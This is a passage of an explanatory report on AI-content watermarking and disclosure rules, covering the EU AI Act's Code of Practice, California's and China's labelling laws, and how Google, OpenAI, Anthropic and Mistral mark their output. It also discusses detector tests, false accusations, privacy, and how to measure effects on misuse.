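By March 2026, the open-weight measure had been removed. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made the elements "going beyond the scope of the AI Act obligations" voluntary. Article 50(2) places its duty on providers of AI systems, such as a chatbot service, and doesn't mention the developers of the underlying models. The final Code only encourages model developers "to implement watermarking at the model level",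 and defines such measures as "purely voluntary".

A developer may follow this advice without putting a mark in the weights, because the final Code's description of model watermarking covers marks added while the model is running. These include sampling watermarks, and users of a downloaded model can leave them out.

The final Code makes other allowances for models that people run themselves. Providers must normally keep their signing keys secure, except where the setting makes this impossible, such as in software on a customer's own computer. They must also usually forbid users to tamper with metadata, but for open-source releases they need only say in the documentation that users should leave it alone.

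The law firm Cooley explains in *EU AI Act* (2026) that a company building a service on someone else's model can't assume the model will come with a watermark, so it may have to add one or demand one in its contract. This puts the duty on a business that regulators can identify, but does little about someone who downloads unmarked weights to deceive people. The abandoned measure would not have stopped a determined person either, but it could have covered people who run a model exactly as they downloaded it.

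### California, China and the ban on intimate images

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European duty. According to Indicator, it requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector if their services are accessible in the state. As passed in 2024, it covers pictures, video and audio but not text. China acted earlier. *Generative AI and watermarking*, a 2023 European Parliament briefing, reports that the country had already taken steps to ban generated images without watermarks. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on generated content, both visibly and in file metadata.

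The EU has also banned some systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. According to the law firm Steptoe, it covers lifelike pictures, video, sound and similar material that shows the intimate parts or sexual activity of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, and explicit" consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, with limited exceptions.

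It covers more than apps designed to undress people in photographs. According to another law firm, Paul Weiss, it also covers systems for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A watermark would not make such an image acceptable, so providers need safeguards that prevent it, such as filters or the concept erasure described earlier. Regulators and courts will have to decide what is adequate for a downloadable image generator whose safeguards users can remove by further training.

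### How four companies mark their output

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks, and its text version adds the mark during sampling. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it would release the text version as open source. Since then, Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, and OpenAI has begun adding SynthID to its generated images. The table compares what the four companies do.

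| Company | What it marks | Who can switch the mark off | Who can check | What a check can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text, along with pictures and other media | Google, for Gemini; other developers decide for themselves if they use the open-source version | Users worldwide, since 7 October 2026 | Much about short or very predictable text |
| OpenAI | Pictures and other files; text and code in the EU under a plan from October | OpenAI | The public, for images, audio and PDFs | That a picture is accurate, unedited or in its proper context |
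| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models worldwide, and supported files | Anthropic | The public for files, approved organisations for text | Whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it |
| Mistral | Text and files | Business customers, in the API and Studio; users of Vibe can't | The public | Which part of a document carries the mark |

OpenAI had been reluctant to watermark text. An August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described a method that was highly accurate and withstood local paraphrasing, but was trivial to get around by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text, and that the mark could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. It prioritised pictures and sound,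 where it considered the risks higher.

OpenAI's position changed with the law. It announced its support for the Code in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), the day after the Code came out. In October, Bonk reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026) that the company would mark text and code generated in the EU. Program code will be harder to mark than text, because short programs had few places for a watermark in earlier experiments.

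Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere. It says this is because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. The watermark also appears when people use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A regional mark would affect fewer people, but text crosses borders easily. If OpenAI marks only what people generate in the EU, an essay written with ChatGPT in Boston and handed in at a university in Dublin will carry no mark.

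The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Claude's users cannot turn off the watermark. But Anthropic warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry it when a developer changes certain sampling settings. The company describes the watermark as working "at the model level", meaning that it appears in every Claude product, though the mark comes from the sampling step rather than the weights.

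Mistral always marks output from Vibe, its assistant, but leaves marking off by default for businesses that use its models through its programming interface (API) or its Studio platform. It reasons that some of these businesses may prefer their own marking system. The drawback is that marking then depends on each business's decision, and some businesses may never read the documentation.

A company that runs a model can mark the model's output even if it didn't train the model. Mistral, for example, adds its mark to text from other developers' models that it hosts on Vibe.

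### A test of thirteen companies' detectors

Indicator tested the public detectors in August 2026 with WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. They chose 13 companies whose estimated traffic put them above California's threshold. The companies were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral and TikTok, along with two makers of video avatars, HeyGen and Synthesia, and two audio generators, ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

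Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in all. Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of those that did, only one had a tool that correctly identified every picture made with the company's own generator.

The count of missing detectors is good evidence that many large companies weren't ready, since anyone looking for such a tool would have had the same trouble finding one. The accuracy result is harder to interpret, because a detector would fall short of a perfect score whether it missed one picture or nearly all of them. It also doesn't show how often the tools would wrongly flag a real photograph, since it concerns only missed pictures.

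Some of these companies may still have been within the law in Europe, which gave older systems until December, but California allowed no such delay. The count is also out of date, because Google's public detector reached users worldwide in October and Mistral released its own on 2 December.

### Why text is harder for the public to check

Text detectors have been slower to reach the public. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, published by EUobserver on 2 December as the European transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the first text watermarks while at OpenAI, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools.

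The Code partly allows for this absence by letting providers limit text detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, because a weak result could mislead other people. The restriction is meant to last only until better detectors become standard. Anthropic has taken this option and offers its text detector in private preview to such organisations and to some businesses that must check their own output.

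Limiting access to a detector also makes it harder to use the detector to remove marks, as does the Code's suggested limit on the number of requests. Mistral has opened a verification page to everyone, which is more useful to ordinary readers but also to anyone trying to remove the mark. Comparing Mistral's page with Anthropic's restricted service could eventually show how much limiting access matters.

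Access to Anthropic's detector is restricted. A university can apply to use it, but a student accused of submitting Claude's work may have no way to repeat the check. The Code requires providers to supply results, on request, as a signed file that includes a hash of the text and the time of the check. A student could use this file to confirm which version of the essay the university tested, but would still have to trust that the detector is accurate.

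Even a public detector helps only someone who knows which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies offering the same open-weight model, each with its own watermarking key. A reader checking a suspicious post would have to ask all 100, and each extra detector would increase the chance of a false alarm.

The measures due by February 2027 are meant to solve this problem. A signpost in the content could identify the right detector, so that a reader needs to try only one. The second draft of the Code would have required this signpost in pictures, audio and video, though it acknowledged that a mark everyone can read isn't guaranteed to be secure. Someone could remove the mark or copy it onto other content. The final Code makes the signpost one of several options. A company that runs an open-weight model but hasn't signed the Code might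 not adopt any of them.

### Content without a mark

A missing mark is weak evidence that content is not AI-generated. OpenAI warns that a picture may still come from its tools if someone has stripped the metadata, if the watermark has degraded, or if the picture is older than the marking system. Anthropic gives similar reasons for text and adds that a passage may be very short or heavily edited. Providers' checks would also find no mark in content from an unmarked open-weight model.

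Forensic detectors look for signs of generation in the content itself, so they don't need a mark. In 2024, OpenAI tested one on pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator. It recognised about 98 per cent of them and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5 per cent of pictures that no AI had made. But it attributed 5 to 10 per cent of pictures from other AI models to DALL·E 3. That error is serious for finding out which company's tool someone used, but less so for checking whether a photograph is real.

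OpenAI ran these tests itself, and certain changes to the pictures reduced the detector's accuracy. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded in 2026 that forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so the Code makes it optional. A forensic detector's errors are also harder to predict than a watermark detector's, because it has to learn what generated content looks like, and this changes with every new model.

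### What happens after an upload

Most people see a generated picture on a social platform, not in the app that made it. The platform may compress the file, remove its metadata, or both. OpenAI points out that a record of origin is useful only if it survives beyond the first platform. It has had its software certified as conforming to the C2PA standard so that others can read and pass on its records. The Code encourages signatories that operate platforms to preserve metadata but doesn't require them to.

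A platform might read a picture's signed record, show viewers a label and then delete the record from the file, or it might keep the record and show no label. Indicator has audited how social platforms label AI content, which helps establish what viewers are told. To measure whether the signature and watermark survive posting, researchers would also have to download each posted picture and check for both.

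An audit of a platform's labelling should account for how many pictures were marked to begin with. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators before the European marking duty began and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. If a platform's users post few marked pictures, a small number of labels may be due more to the generators than to the platform.

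### Accusations, privacy and stigma

The most common objection to Claude's watermark is that it could make a person's own writing look AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who drafts a statement and asks Claude to tidy it up, after which the statement might carry an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts this kind of proofreading, and that a publisher can in some cases print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label.

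Anthropic replies that the watermark can exist only in words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects a few commas and returns the rest unchanged, there may be too little signal to detect. This fits the mathematics described earlier, because a model copying a sentence assigns each word a probability close to 1. The risk grows as Claude rewrites more of the text, and nobody can say in general how much rewriting still counts as light editing.

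Translation is the hardest case. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text has a full watermark even though the ideas and arguments are the researcher's own. The detector can't distinguish this paper from one that Claude invented. This is close to the problem that OpenAI raised in 2024, and none of the four companies' marks solves it.

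The fairest response is to limit what people infer from a mark. Anthropic states that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not who the author is. That might be enough for a newspaper or university that bans all use of AI. One that allows AI translation or editing would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts. A busy teacher may treat "probably involved" as proof of cheating.

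Mistral's detector doesn't distinguish a text that is marked throughout from one that is marked only in some passages, so it may flag a whole document because of one generated section. Mistral acknowledges that the detector can also flag unmarked text by mistake, and OpenAI describes errors in its image detector as rare. Neither company gives an error rate in these descriptions, though someone deciding whether to accuse another person would need one.

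Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their conversations. That is plausible if everyone's text is marked with the same key, because the detector can then show only whether that key was used. Outsiders have to trust the company on this, since a provider could in principle give different customers different keys. Mistral's self-hosted customers have their own keys, so a mark made with one points to a particular organisation.

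Checking a text raises a separate privacy problem, because the person checking may have to send a private document to the company that runs the detector. The Code requires providers to delete the document immediately after the check and bars them from using it for almost any other purpose. It also encourages methods that send only data from which the provider can't recover the document's meaning. Publicly checkable watermarks would avoid the upload, but the existing designs need long texts.

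Some users also feared that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Anthropic reports that its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, and cites Google's live experiment with Gemini. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. The evidence on ordinary writing supports the experts. Ratings of writing quality would not, however, reveal the effects on refusals and truthfulness that Verma and colleagues found in smaller models.

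Other critics object to the law itself. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that the threat behind it never really materialised and that the burden will fall hardest on people who use AI properly. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, makes the narrower and more easily supported argument that text watermarks will wrongly flag some writing and miss generated text that someone has translated or heavily rewritten. People who want to deceive have a reason to rewrite the text that honest users lack.

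### Measuring an effect on misuse

Evidence that marking works technically does not show that it reduces misuse. Indicator and WITNESS tested whether detectors exist and recognise pictures, and Google's experiment tested whether users liked the answers. None of them measured fraud, impersonation or cheating. Masnick's claim that the threat never materialised would require such data, as would the opposite claim.

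A mark can prevent harm only if the service adds it, it remains readable after reposting, a platform checks for it, and someone acts on the result before the picture spreads. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of deceptive pictures came from services that mark their output, 70 per cent of those still had a readable mark after reposting, and platforms checked half of the pictures they received. The platforms would then identify 21 per cent of the deceptive pictures (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), so even a good detector might have only a small effect.

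Comparing the months before and after August 2026 would not be enough. The European and Californian rules began on the same day, and companies were releasing more capable models throughout the year. The number of detected fakes might rise because people made more of them or because detectors improved. Misuse through marked services might fall only because people moved to open-weight models.

OpenAI's plan could allow a better comparison. If the company marks text in the EU but not elsewhere, researchers could compare misuse of the same model in both places, before and after the change. They would need OpenAI's records of accounts it suspended for fraud or spam, and would have to allow for people who reach the service through another country. Anthropic's watermark does not allow this comparison because it applies worldwide.
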